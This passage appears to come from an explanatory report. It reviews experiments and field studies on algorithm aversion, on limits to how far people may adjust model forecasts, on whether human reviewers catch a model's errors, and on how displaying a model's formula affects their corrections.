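Bohlen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 280 people who forecast hourly bike rentals. Among participants who could choose whether to use the model, one group had to accept its forecasts unchanged and another could shift each forecast by up to 50 bikes. That limit was about 0.6 times the model's average error of 80 bikes, much the same proportion as the 10-percentile limit in the student task. The model was chosen by 51.1 per cent of those who could not change its forecasts and 73.9 per cent of those who could, so the effect carried over to a different task and a more flexible model.

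The groups' average errors aren't directly comparable because people who could change the forecasts freely had no chance to refuse the model. All 100 of them saw its forecasts, whereas about a quarter of those with the limit of 50 and half of those who couldn't make changes turned the model down and forecast unaided. This may be why the average errors seem to contradict the earlier ranking. They were 128.3 bikes for the no-change group, 109.5 for the limited group, and 100.0 for the free group.

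A rough calculation can separate the effect of refusing the model from the effect of adjusting it. If the model missed by 80 bikes on the hours in the experiment, and refusers were equally accurate in the no-change and limited groups, then the no-change group's average error of 128.3 implies that refusers missed by about 179. Given the limited group's average, people who accepted the model and adjusted it would have missed by about 85, compared with 100 in the free group. Some of that gap is due to selection, because the free group includes people who would have refused the model. Still, this result fits the student experiments better than the raw averages do. However, the difference between limited and free adjustment was not statistically significant.

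Every group's error was larger than the model's stated error of 80. An organisation able to use the model alone would have done better that way than with any of the three arrangements. The 73.9 per cent uptake is a success only compared with letting half the people work alone.

Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had access to its forecasts, but luck could account for nearly all of those 67. Somebody who starts from the model's forecast and makes small random changes will beat it over 20 forecasts a little less than half the time. At most 165 people could both see the forecasts and change them, and 67 is about two fifths of that number. People who forecast unaided made much larger errors, so they had little chance of beating the model by luck. Bohlen and colleagues are more hopeful and infer that access helped people find and correct the model's mistakes, which reads too much into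 the count.

The experiment also tested whether showing people how the model works could replace giving them control. Half the participants saw graphs of how each of the six facts, such as temperature or time of day, moved the forecast up or down. Among participants who had a choice, 63.9 per cent of those who had seen the graphs accepted the model, against 60.2 per cent of the rest, a difference well within chance. Average errors were 108.8 bikes with the graphs and 115.9 without. This difference was not significant either, though the group with graphs did slightly better under all three degrees of control. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the graphs described the model in general, not its forecast for a particular hour. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about explanations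 that accompany each estimate.

Other ways of raising uptake may work better than letting people change the estimates. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on reducing aversion to algorithms and found a small average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The most effective group of measures, at 0.55, changed the setting in which people met the model. The paper recommends further testing of two measures, telling people how many others found the model useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Both leave the estimates untouched, so they avoid the accuracy lost when people make changes.

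### What people compare the model with

Substantial evidence contradicts the assumption, made so far, that people start out reluctant. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164), and let them revise. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among participants told that the figure came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told that it came from earlier participants. The pattern held for forecasts of a song's place in the charts and even for guesses about whether one stranger would find another attractive. When the researchers asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, they on average expected the reverse.

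The disagreement with the student-score results is smaller than it looks, because the two lines of research offer people different alternatives to the model. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to estimate how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before making any estimate, participants chose whose answer would decide their bonus. The model was chosen by 88 per cent of those offered another participant's answer as the alternative, and by 66 per cent of those offered their own. The two groups had almost the same confidence in the model, but people trusted their own judgement more than a stranger's, which explains part of the apparent aversion to models.

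Even 66 per cent is well above the 32 and 47 per cent in the student task. Participants in that task knew the model's average error, while these participants had no information about its performance, and knowing a model's errors tends to reduce trust in it. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to the stated error. Sele and Chugunova had participants choose between a model and another participant, and found that being able to change the estimates raised preference for the model by only about 7 percentage points.

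People can give a model's advice more weight than a stranger's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that an algorithm had combined the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24, when equal weighting would have been about right. They gave the algorithm's advice 0.34, when it should have received nearly all the weight, since one more guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314. Participants therefore relied more on the algorithm than on the single person, but fell further short of the right weight for it.

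People are less likely to favour a model's advice over an expert's than over a stranger's. Logg and colleagues cite a study in which people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation more often than a computer's. Such results are hard to call a bias, because nobody has established how much weight the doctor's recommendation deserved. Experts who receive advice may discount it whether it comes from a model or a person. In the last of Logg and colleagues' main experiments, 70 national-security professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and with the algorithm's advice they forecast less accurately than 301 members of the public. The accuracy comparison rests on only three events, so one surprising outcome could have shifted it considerably. Still, the experiment suggests that specialist staff may not behave like participants in online experiments.

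In many organisations, the person who decides has not made their own estimate. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, gave 138 people, many of them working in sales or accounting, two forecasts of a division's sales growth and asked what figure they would report to top management. One forecast, 4.2 per cent, always came from the accountant who normally did the job. The other, 5.9 per cent, came from either a second accountant or an AI system. When both sources had equally good records, the average reported figure did not differ meaningfully between the second accountant (4.70 per cent) and the AI (4.66 per cent). Kotzian and colleagues conclude that much of the aversion to algorithms in earlier experiments was attachment to a forecast that people had worked to produce themselves.

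When the second source in the experiment had clearly been more accurate in the past, participants should have reported about 5.9, but they reported 4.88 when that source was the accountant and 4.71 when it was the AI. They put only 30 to 40 per cent of the weight on the better forecast. With about 35 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI and the accountant, but it clearly shows that people stayed too close to the usual source in both cases.

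Reviews of many studies agree that whether people prefer a model or a person depends on the situation. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), the large review of preferences for AI mentioned earlier found that people favoured AI more in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour, which is a reason to give less weight to staff surveys about a planned tool. For advice from generative AI, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* reports that people who must act on the advice strongly prefer a human source, while bystanders have no such preference. People accept models most readily for tasks such as numeric forecasts from recorded facts, so an organisation should find out whether its own staff refuse the model before letting them change its estimates to win their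 acceptance.

### Accepting a model and then overriding it

In the experiments on numeric estimation, people who accepted the model under a limit had to stay near its estimates. Without a limit, people can accept a model and still depart far from what it recommends, as an experiment on pricing, a different kind of task, shows. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, had 300 participants act as firms that competed in pairs over five matches of many rounds each. A third set prices without help, a third could hand over pricing to an algorithm for a whole match, and a third could receive the algorithm's price as a recommendation and override it in any round. The algorithm had learned in simulation to charge the highest price customers would pay while the competitor did the same, and to punish undercutting with a low price.

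Adoption ranged from 45 to 86 per cent across the two arrangements and the five matches. On average, about 53 per cent adopted the algorithm when the decision was binding and about 82 per cent when they could override it, so the option to override added 29 points. Adoption fell over time in both groups, and faster when it was binding. Part of the reason is specific to competition, since some rivals repeatedly undercut firms that had committed to the algorithm. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), a forecasting experiment with 87 people, instead estimated that reliance on the model's advice grew over successive tasks.

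The extra adopters often didn't follow the advice. When the algorithm recommended the high price, participants charged it between 50 and 79 per cent of the time, depending on the match. Firms earned 120 points each per round when both had given the algorithm full control, but about 69 when both had adopted it as a source of recommendations, roughly what pairs in the same group earned when neither used it. Market prices in the final match were lower in both groups with the algorithm than among people who had no algorithm, and lowest where people could override it. The lower prices benefited customers, but high uptake hid the algorithm's failure to raise firms' profits as a source of recommendations.

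Estimation lacks this strategic side, since a forecaster who ignores good advice doesn't provoke a competitor, but the lesson about measurement still applies. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI help in negotiation, similarly concludes from earlier research that adoption is a poor measure of effectiveness. An organisation that reports how many of its staff "use" a forecasting model should also report how far their final numbers are from the model's.

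### Setting the limit

The choice depends mainly on whether people can refuse to use the model and whether they have relevant information that the model lacks. If they can't refuse and have only the same facts, delegating to the model is most accurate, though letting people make small changes increases their satisfaction with little loss of accuracy. If they can refuse, allowing small changes is worthwhile for accuracy too. The evidence gives no reason to prefer a limit of 10 percentiles to 2 in that case, since about as many people chose the model under the tighter limit and their estimates stayed closer to the model's.

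When managers know something the model doesn't, a limit that blocks large mistakes also blocks large corrections. The model of the retailer in the previous section misses weekly demand by 14.8 units on average, but by 40 in the one week in ten that has a festival. If managers may move each forecast by up to 5 units, they can cut the festival-week miss to 35 at best, which brings the overall average down to 14.3. If they may instead replace one forecast in ten with their own, and they do so in festival weeks, the average falls to 13.3, as it did when managers took over those weeks. A cap on the number of changes therefore suits knowledge that is rare and important. However, a manager can't know in March whether a more deserving case will turn up in October, and may make unnecessary changes at the end of the year to use up the allowance.

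When people's private knowledge matters in most cases, tightly limiting how much they can change the estimate is a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters with important information the model lacks may sometimes improve accuracy by making large adjustments. Their participants were students and online workers who had only the nine facts, and the researchers say that studies of professional forecasters would be especially useful.

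The most serious objection to small limits is that they get people to accept a model without letting them oversee it. Someone who may move an estimate by only 2 percentiles can't fix it for a student whom the model puts at the 58th percentile but who belongs at the 85th. This hardly matters for bike rentals, because the participants knew the limit (they had to type out a sentence describing it) and the arrangement achieved its purpose of getting more people to use a better forecast. The problem is much more serious when the estimate affects a credit score or a university place. A reviewer with such a small margin may come to feel responsible for outcomes they couldn't have changed, and an applicant who hears that a person checked the estimate will assume that the person could have corrected it. The EU requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or reverse the output,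 which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 2 percentiles, or even 10.

An organisation can let staff change an estimate by a small amount without explanation, to help them accept the model. It can also allow larger changes if they write down a reason or get a colleague's agreement, so that they can still correct serious errors. None of these experiments tested this combination, and the extra step might deter good corrections as well as bad ones. This arrangement would at least give the organisation a record of when staff thought the model was badly wrong and why, which it could later compare with the outcomes.

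## Finding out whether people's changes improve the estimates

The right limit on changes depends on how often people's changes correct errors and how often they are guesswork. Neither staff confidence nor the number of changes is a measure of this. Studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about people's changes, mostly because the people studied had different information available to them.

### A small loss in the student-score task

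Sele and Chugunova compared delegation with a human in the loop on estimates of American students' maths percentiles. Of their 292 participants, mostly students at a technical university in Zurich, 108 had to accept every estimate and 184 could change each one by any amount. Both groups chose between estimates from the model and estimates from another participant. Sele and Chugunova picked human estimates within 2 percentiles of the model's for every student, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Any difference in accuracy between the groups therefore comes almost entirely from the changes.

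Under delegation, participants chose the model 66 per cent of the time, and being able to change the estimates raised this to 73 per cent. Those who could make changes altered the estimate 63 per cent of the time, even though it was already filled in, so they were not approving every estimate.

People's changes made the estimates slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with a human in the loop and 17.4 under delegation, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). People who could make changes were still more confident in their final numbers, with an average confidence of 48 out of 100, compared with 41 under delegation.

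Participants' changes were still better than random ones. They moved the estimates by 6.9 percentiles on average, counting those they left alone as changes of zero, so a typical change was about 11. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, random changes of that size would have raised the average error by about 1.4 percentiles. The actual rise was 0.6, so people moved the estimates in the right direction more often than chance would have, but they moved them too far. Halving every change would have halved the benefit of moving in the right direction and cut the harm from the size of the changes to about a quarter. By this rough arithmetic, the changes would then not have raised the average error.

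### Whether anyone could have spotted the large errors

Sele and Chugunova worry more about how participants handled large errors than about the average loss. They classed the quarter of estimates that missed by 26 percentiles or more as large errors. Participants changed 60 per cent of these and 64 per cent of the rest, and their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the others. In their short summary of the study, Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail to act as an emergency brake.

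People can correct a model's large errors only if they can recognise them. Participants saw the same nine facts as the model, so most of its large errors came from things they couldn't see either, such as a student having flu on the day of the test. At best, we could expect them to change estimates with large and small errors about equally often, and the rates of 60 and 64 per cent are close.

The remaining gap may be due to the particular students used. All participants judged the same 20 students, so the large errors come from about five of them. The statistical tests allow for differences between participants, but they can't show whether five other students would have produced the same result. Participants also tended not to change estimates below 42 or above about 65. If several of the five students had such estimates, that tendency alone could produce the gap.

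People who changed an estimate moved the model's numbers by about 0.9 percentiles less than another participant's, which Sele and Chugunova also see as automation bias. The label fits badly, because the changes in this experiment did more harm than good, so staying close to the estimate was better. Final estimates were slightly worse after the model's advice than after the human advice (18.3 against 17.7), but that difference is well within what chance could produce.

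Sele and Chugunova deliberately did not tell participants how any student had actually done, because in many real uses the outcome comes late. They also doubt that experts would have done better, because earlier work suggests that experts rely on advice less, and their participants probably gained from relying on it. This may be true of experts who see only the same nine facts, but a school counsellor's advantage is knowing the student, which the experiment did not test. They also raise the possibility that a model may use more facts than a person can take in, in which case the reviewer's changes are likely to make the estimates worse by more than 0.6 percentiles. Their result applies most directly to a clerk who checks scores against the same form that supplied the model's inputs.

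### Why control helped in some experiments and hurt in this one

In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, letting people change the estimates improved a group's accuracy because more of them chose to use the model. When Sele and Chugunova used the same task and model, letting people change the estimates lowered accuracy. What happened to people who turned the model down explains the difference.

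In the earlier experiments, people who did not choose the model forecast alone and did much worse than it. In the Zurich experiment, they got a number from another participant that was nearly identical to the model's. Persuading them to choose the model therefore could not improve accuracy, and only people's changes to the estimates could affect it. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar loss of accuracy from unrestricted changes when they did not let people choose whether to use the model.

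If the Zurich participants had faced the choice in the earlier experiments, those who declined the model would have forecast alone. Suppose they had missed by 6.3 percentiles more than the model, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' figures. The rise in uptake from 66 to 73 per cent would then have saved almost exactly as much error as the changes added. In the earlier experiments, control reduced error overall because uptake rose by more than 20 points and limits kept the changes small.

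A manager reading either result therefore needs to know what staff do when they don't use the model. If they fall back on a spreadsheet and guesswork, giving them a little control may be an easy way to get them to use the model. But persuading them gains nothing if they would otherwise use an equally good source, as in Zurich.

### Planners and demand forecasts

Demand planners, who forecast how much of each product a company will sell, often know things that the forecasting software doesn't. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of own-label cleaning products. In each company, software produced a forecast from past sales and planners could change it. They changed about 75 per cent of the forecasts overall, and 91 per cent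 at the food company. The drug company held 17 meetings a month to review its forecasts, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes lowered the average error by 3.6 percentage points, with each error measured as a percentage of actual sales. Large changes usually helped, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made the forecasts worse. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make large changes only when they have solid news, because senior managers will notice if those forecasts go wrong. Many of the small changes seemed meant to show that somebody was doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts at the start of the agenda than at the end, when they are tired.

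Uninformed changes do more damage the larger they are. But these planners made large changes mostly when they had relevant information, so a tight limit on size would have blocked the useful changes and allowed the small ones.

Changes that raised a forecast did much worse than changes that lowered it. More than a third of the upward changes at the three companies went in the wrong direction, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 percentage points if the planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts.

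Part of that figure probably comes from the error measure. A forecast of 100 when sales are 50 counts as an error of 100 per cent, while a forecast of 50 when sales are 100 counts as only 50 per cent. Forecasts that are too high therefore look worse than equally bad forecasts that are too low, which puts upward changes at a disadvantage. The measure doesn't explain the changes that went in the wrong direction, however. In a later analysis of the data, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) also found that upward changes went in the wrong direction more often than downward ones.

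Upward changes by the retailer's planners raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent, but the planners were often estimating how much to stock rather than the most likely demand. If the most likely demand for a product is 500 units, a shop that stocks 500 will often run out, so a planner would enter 550 to be safe. The planners called this number a forecast too, and other managers could easily have taken it for the expected demand. Before anyone judges whether people improve a model's estimates, they need to check that the people and the model are estimating the same quantity.

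These findings are almost twenty years old, and the software has changed. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million forecasts that a machine-learning system made for a large European retailer in 2019, each for one product in one shop on one day. Planners' large upward changes were frequent and often inaccurate. Their large downward changes were rarer but generally more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve the forecasts. Planners using the newer software were therefore still biased towards raising forecasts, and the rule that large changes are good ones held only for downward changes.

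*Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023) analysed six datasets from different industries and found that only about half of the changed forecasts were more accurate than the originals. Small random changes would also improve a forecast about half the time. But the size of the effects matters too, because a planner whose changes help only half the time can still be worth having if the gains in accuracy are large and the losses small.

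Accuracy may not be what the company cares about either. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, ran a field experiment at a spare-parts chain where software turns demand forecasts into stock levels. Their web appendix lists 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the employees responsible for them. Letting merchants override the forecasts raised profit by 4.92 per cent on average compared with leaving everything to the software. The researchers also confirmed that better forecasts need not mean more profit. One reason is that stocking too few of a high-margin part loses more money than stocking a few too many of a cheap one. A merchant may allow for this, but an accuracy measure doesn't.

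This is better evidence than the earlier studies of planners because it comes from an experiment comparing changes with no changes, whereas the earlier researchers had to infer the effect from the forecasts planners chose to alter. But merchants changed only one input, and the software still worked out what to stock, so the experiment doesn't establish that they would do as well if they could override the final stock levels.

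### Call workers and a faulty risk score

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied people who had to decide whether to act on estimates that were sometimes plainly wrong. When somebody reports possible neglect or abuse of a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. This is a classification task, but since August 2016 a model has given each report a score from 1 to 20, based on the probability that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the score for placement is 18 or more, the software marks the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

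Some time after the launch, it emerged that a fault was making database queries return zeros where the records held something else, which corrupted some of the model's inputs. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the workers saw and what they did.

Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports that the software marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. They investigated reports that should have been mandatory about equally often whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. Except in the top range,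 they were worse at noticing scores that were too high than scores that were too low.

The results of the investigations support the workers' judgement. When investigators visited families whose displayed score was between 11 and 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15 per cent of the rest. Nobody knows what investigators would have found if they had visited the families whose reports workers closed.

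De-Arteaga and her colleagues interpret this as people identifying and overriding the model's mistakes, but the figures don't prove that anybody noticed a wrong score. A worker who never looked at the score, and went only by the call and the family's records, would also have investigated the underrated cases more often, because those cases looked more serious. Workers weren't ignoring the scores, however. Among reports whose correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the launch to 71 per cent after it, while the overall rate stayed at about 45 per cent. Workers seem to have given the score some weight while still forming their own view of each case. This is encouraging for anyone designing such a system, because it is easier to get staff to read the file than to get them to detect software faults.

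The researchers attribute the result largely to the workers' access to information. The workers heard the call and could look up the county's records, which still held the correct history when the model's inputs did not. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. New staff who have always had one might rely on it more, a question the researchers raise but could not answer. The study is retrospective because deliberately showing false risk scores to child-protection staff would be unethical.

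A "correct" score here is what the same model produces with the right inputs. The workers resisted errors caused by a data fault, so we can learn little from the comparison with recalculated scores about whether they could have improved on the model when its inputs were right. The participants in Zurich were trying to do that, but they had no call to listen to or record to look up.

### Private information and a fixed habit of weighting

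Private information is anything relevant to the estimate that the person knows and the model doesn't use. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (Hewage, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues, 2025) describes how planners at health sites in developing countries change forecasts because the recorded data don't reflect true demand. If a clinic ran out of an injectable contraceptive in March, it will have recorded few doses that month, and a model fitted to those records will underestimate demand, but the planner remembers the shortage. Planners may also know that a product is about to be discontinued.

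People who have information the model lacks also have to use it in the right cases. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, argue that people instead take a weighted average of their own estimate and the model's, with roughly the same weight every time. They call this naïve advice-weighting. For example, a store manager might give their own estimate a weight of 0.4 every week, even in the week of a local festival that the model has no data on.

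| | Ordinary week | Festival week |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own estimate | 110 | 160 |
| Actual demand | 100 | 160 |
| Final estimate with a fixed weight of 0.4 | 104 | 124 |
| Final estimate if the manager changes it only for the festival | 100 | 160 |

In the ordinary week, the manager knows nothing the model doesn't, and the extra 10 units are noise in their judgement. The fixed weight lets some of that noise into the final estimate. In the festival week, the manager knows something decisive, but using the fixed weight discards more than half of it. Giving the manager more weight would improve the festival estimate but worsen the ordinary ones, and giving them less would do the opposite. Even the best single weight from the formula for combining a person with a model would have this problem.

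Balakrishnan and her co-authors tested this with an online task in which people predicted demand for 20 products and could see a model's predictions. Participants did tend to average their own prediction with the model's at a constant weight, which raised their error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the model used, but not its formula, cut their error by 25 per cent, since they could then work out which of their own facts were new to the model. In a third, steering people away from averaging and towards changing the prediction based only on private information cut error by 34 per cent.

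A designer can build the same idea into the question staff answer. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared the usual question, "What is your forecast?", with asking only for the adjustment that a person's private information justifies, which the organisation then adds to the model's estimate. They proved that the narrower question gives more accurate predictions when people are somewhat erratic. A store manager who produces a whole forecast must weigh past sales, prices and the season as well as the festival, and makes random errors in all of it. A manager asked only how many extra units the festival will sell makes random errors only about the festival. The advantage is larger when people are less consistent in using data the model already has, and smaller when they are less consistent in using what only they know. A perfectly consistent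 forecaster would do equally well with either question. Experiments with students and online workers supported the theory.

Real outside information can still mislead people. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* reports two experiments in which forecasters adjusted statistical forecasts for upcoming promotions. They were given the average increase in sales from promotions, along with other facts and comments. They misinterpreted this extra material, and it distracted them from the average. A planner who hears a promising story about next month's promotion would do better to start from how much past promotions raised sales and adjust that figure only a little.

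### Signs that changes will help

The most useful question about a proposed change is whether the reason for it comes from outside the model's data. A supplier's strike or a competitor's empty shelves would count, but a feeling that the number looks low would not. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, managers deciding which products to stock overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have in 38 per cent of cases, and failed to step in where they might have helped in about 10 per cent. Their judgement appeared more valuable when they relied on something missing from the historical data, as with new products.

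It is less clear whether people help more when demand is uncertain. According to FM magazine's account, managers add more value when demand is volatile. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found in a field experiment in retail that people added most to machine-learning forecasts when the horizon was long and uncertainty was low, and least when the horizon was short and uncertainty was high. The first finding is about stock decisions and the second is about forecasts. "Uncertainty" may also cover two different situations. Demand can swing because of events that a manager hears about in advance, or because customers are unpredictable, and the manager can contribute only in the first situation.

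Information the model lacks can also be supplied automatically. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a planner's job to an AI agent built on a language model. A general forecasting model that used only past sales predicted daily ticket sales on a Chinese air route over the Spring Festival, and its average error during the holiday was 857 tickets a day. The agent looked up the holiday dates and the previous year's pattern and revised the forecast, which reduced the average error to 102. This is only one holiday on one route, but the information was easy to get. If staff keep making changes because of something the organisation already has on file, it would be better to give that information to the model and save people's attention for things nobody has written down.

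People's changes are also more likely to help when they get feedback that they can connect to what they did. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, examined about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional forecasting model to one based on AI. Planners lowered forecasts that were too high, raised those that were too low, and made smaller changes as the system improved. They could do this because sales figures showed how earlier forecasts had turned out, feedback that the participants in Zurich never received. In laboratory experiments, McKinley and colleagues also found that people reacted more strongly to errors from a system labelled as AI than to the same errors from a traditional model, so people may intervene too much after a run of bad forecasts from a new system. Where a model keeps erring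 in one direction, refitting it will remove the error with less work than having a team of planners correct it.

The planners in the four British companies saw sales figures too, and still raised forecasts that were already too high. Fildes and Goodwin noticed that people found explanations for every movement in a sales graph, including random ones. In their survey of 149 forecasters, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record the reasons for changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. A planner who can't look up why they raised last year's forecast will learn little from finding that it was too high. In other settings, people get more feedback on some decisions than on others. A child-welfare worker eventually hears about the families that investigators visited, but usually hears nothing more about a closed report unless somebody reports the child again.

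People can correct only the errors they can detect from the information they have. A loan officer reading an application can see that somebody entered a monthly income in the field for annual income, but not that the borrower will lose their job next spring. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly contrast recognising that a machine has labelled a dog as a cat, which almost anyone can do, with predicting which students will succeed, which people do much less reliably.

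Before appointing reviewers, an organisation can test whether its staff are able to spot bad estimates. It can mix the model's worst misses with past estimates that were about right, and ask experienced staff to pick out the bad ones using only what was on file at the time. Staff shouldn't be told how many are bad, because almost any error looks obvious to someone who knows it is there. If they do no better than chance, letting them change estimates will not protect against the model's worst errors. If they succeed mainly by spotting wrong inputs, a program that flags implausible entries could catch many of the same errors, and it would check every file.

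## Choosing when the estimate appears and what explains it

Whether people catch a model's bad estimates also depends on when the screen's designer has the estimate appear and what comes with it. The estimate can be filled in already as the answer, shown beside the facts of the case, or revealed only after the person has entered a number of their own. It can come with nothing, the model's formula, some other explanation, or a warning that the case is unusual. The largest set of experiments on the question found that showing the formula can make it harder for a reviewer to see where the model goes wrong, though most people would expect it to help.

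### One model, four displays

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Each apartment came with eight facts, among them the floor area, the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the distance to the subway. For all but one apartment, everybody who had a model saw the same estimate, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Only the presentation differed. Some participants had a model that used just two of the facts, bathrooms and floor area, while others had one that used all eight. Some saw the formula and others saw only its output. The two-input formula was

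price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-input model was about as accurate, so the display could vary without the quality of the advice changing.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. Participants practiced on ten apartments, with the real prices revealed, and then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's estimate, saw the actual estimate, and then gave their own.

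People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's estimates much more accurately than anyone else. People who saw the eight-input formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no formula. A formula apparently helps people predict a model's estimates only when it is short enough to work out in their heads.

Being able to anticipate the model's estimates did not make people follow them. On the ten ordinary apartments, people shown the two-input formula set prices as far from the model's estimates as people given a hidden eight-input model, even though they reported slightly more confidence in the model (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale). Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because people with any version of the model were more accurate than people without one but less accurate than the model itself. The group shown the eight-input formula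 deviated most from the estimates and made the largest errors. The researchers decided to single out that group only after seeing the results, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 750 new people and all prices divided by ten.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test had one bedroom and, respectively, two and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are to go with it. The two-bathroom apartment was real. It had 750 square feet and sold for $649,000, while the two-input model's estimate was $1.19 million. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment, with 726 square feet:

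3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Participants had good reason to doubt this. During practice they had seen a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet that sold for $849,000, and two more bathrooms are very unlikely to add $700,000 to the value of a one-bedroom apartment.

People who had a model gave higher prices for both apartments than people who had none, probably because the model's estimate acted as an anchor. The model had helped them price ordinary apartments but made them worse at pricing these two. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula also corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't. The difference, calculated from the variances that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues publish, was about $37,000 on an estimate of $1.5 million. In the second experiment it was about $6,700 on an estimate of $150,000. The effect is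 well established but fairly small, at 2 to 5 per cent of the price. By comparison, the model missed the price of the real two-bathroom apartment by more than $500,000. The evidence for that apartment is mixed, because people who could see the formula moved about as far from the model's estimate as the others did, but their prices were further from the truth.

The researchers propose two causes that could work together. The first is overload, since a screen full of coefficients and products leaves people less attention for the odd combination of rooms. The second is anchoring on one's own guess of the model's estimate, which stayed on the screen while participants gave their own price. Those with the formula could work out that the model would estimate about $1.5 million, and then had that number in front of them. Those without it seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange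 layout, so they guessed too low, and that guess pulled their final price in the right direction.

The researchers raise a third possibility when setting out their hypotheses, that people may accept a number more readily once they understand where it comes from. In that case the formula would do harm by making the number more persuasive, and pointing out the oddity might not be enough to undo it.

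### Estimating first, and flagging the odd case

In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then saw each apartment again with their first price and the model's estimate, and gave a final price. This time the formula made no detectable difference to how far people corrected the two odd apartments. It also didn't make them follow the model more closely on the ordinary ones, as measured by either distance from the model's estimate or weight of advice. Attributing the estimates to a human expert instead of a model made no difference either. That contrasts with Logg and colleagues' finding that people prefer an algorithm's advice, perhaps because these participants saw twelve estimates and could judge their quality directly.

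Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing each apartment first made people look at it properly before the formula could distract them. That is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways. Participants had three practice apartments instead of ten, and they never guessed the model's estimate, so no high guess of their own was left on the screen. Everyone gave a first price, so there is no comparison group that didn't. The result shows that a visible formula doesn't always do harm, but it is only weak evidence that the first estimate removed the harm.

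The evidence for a written flag is better because the fourth experiment assigned it at random. This experiment had 800 participants and no longer asked them to guess the model's estimate. A red message above each of the two odd apartments pointed out the "unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms to half of the participants and asked them to take it into account. One apartment was the three-bathroom one described earlier. The other had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model's estimate for it was $1.14 million.

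People who saw the flag moved further from the model's estimate on both apartments, by about a third of a standard deviation when converted from the published test statistics. Among people who saw no flag, those shown the formula again stayed closer to the inflated estimates, by a similar amount. With the flag, the formula made no detectable difference for the larger apartment (p = 0.996). For the smaller one, the difference was not significant (p = 0.10), though some of it may have remained. This fits the overload explanation better than the idea that the formula persuades people, because people who were shown where to look could see the formula and still reject its answer.

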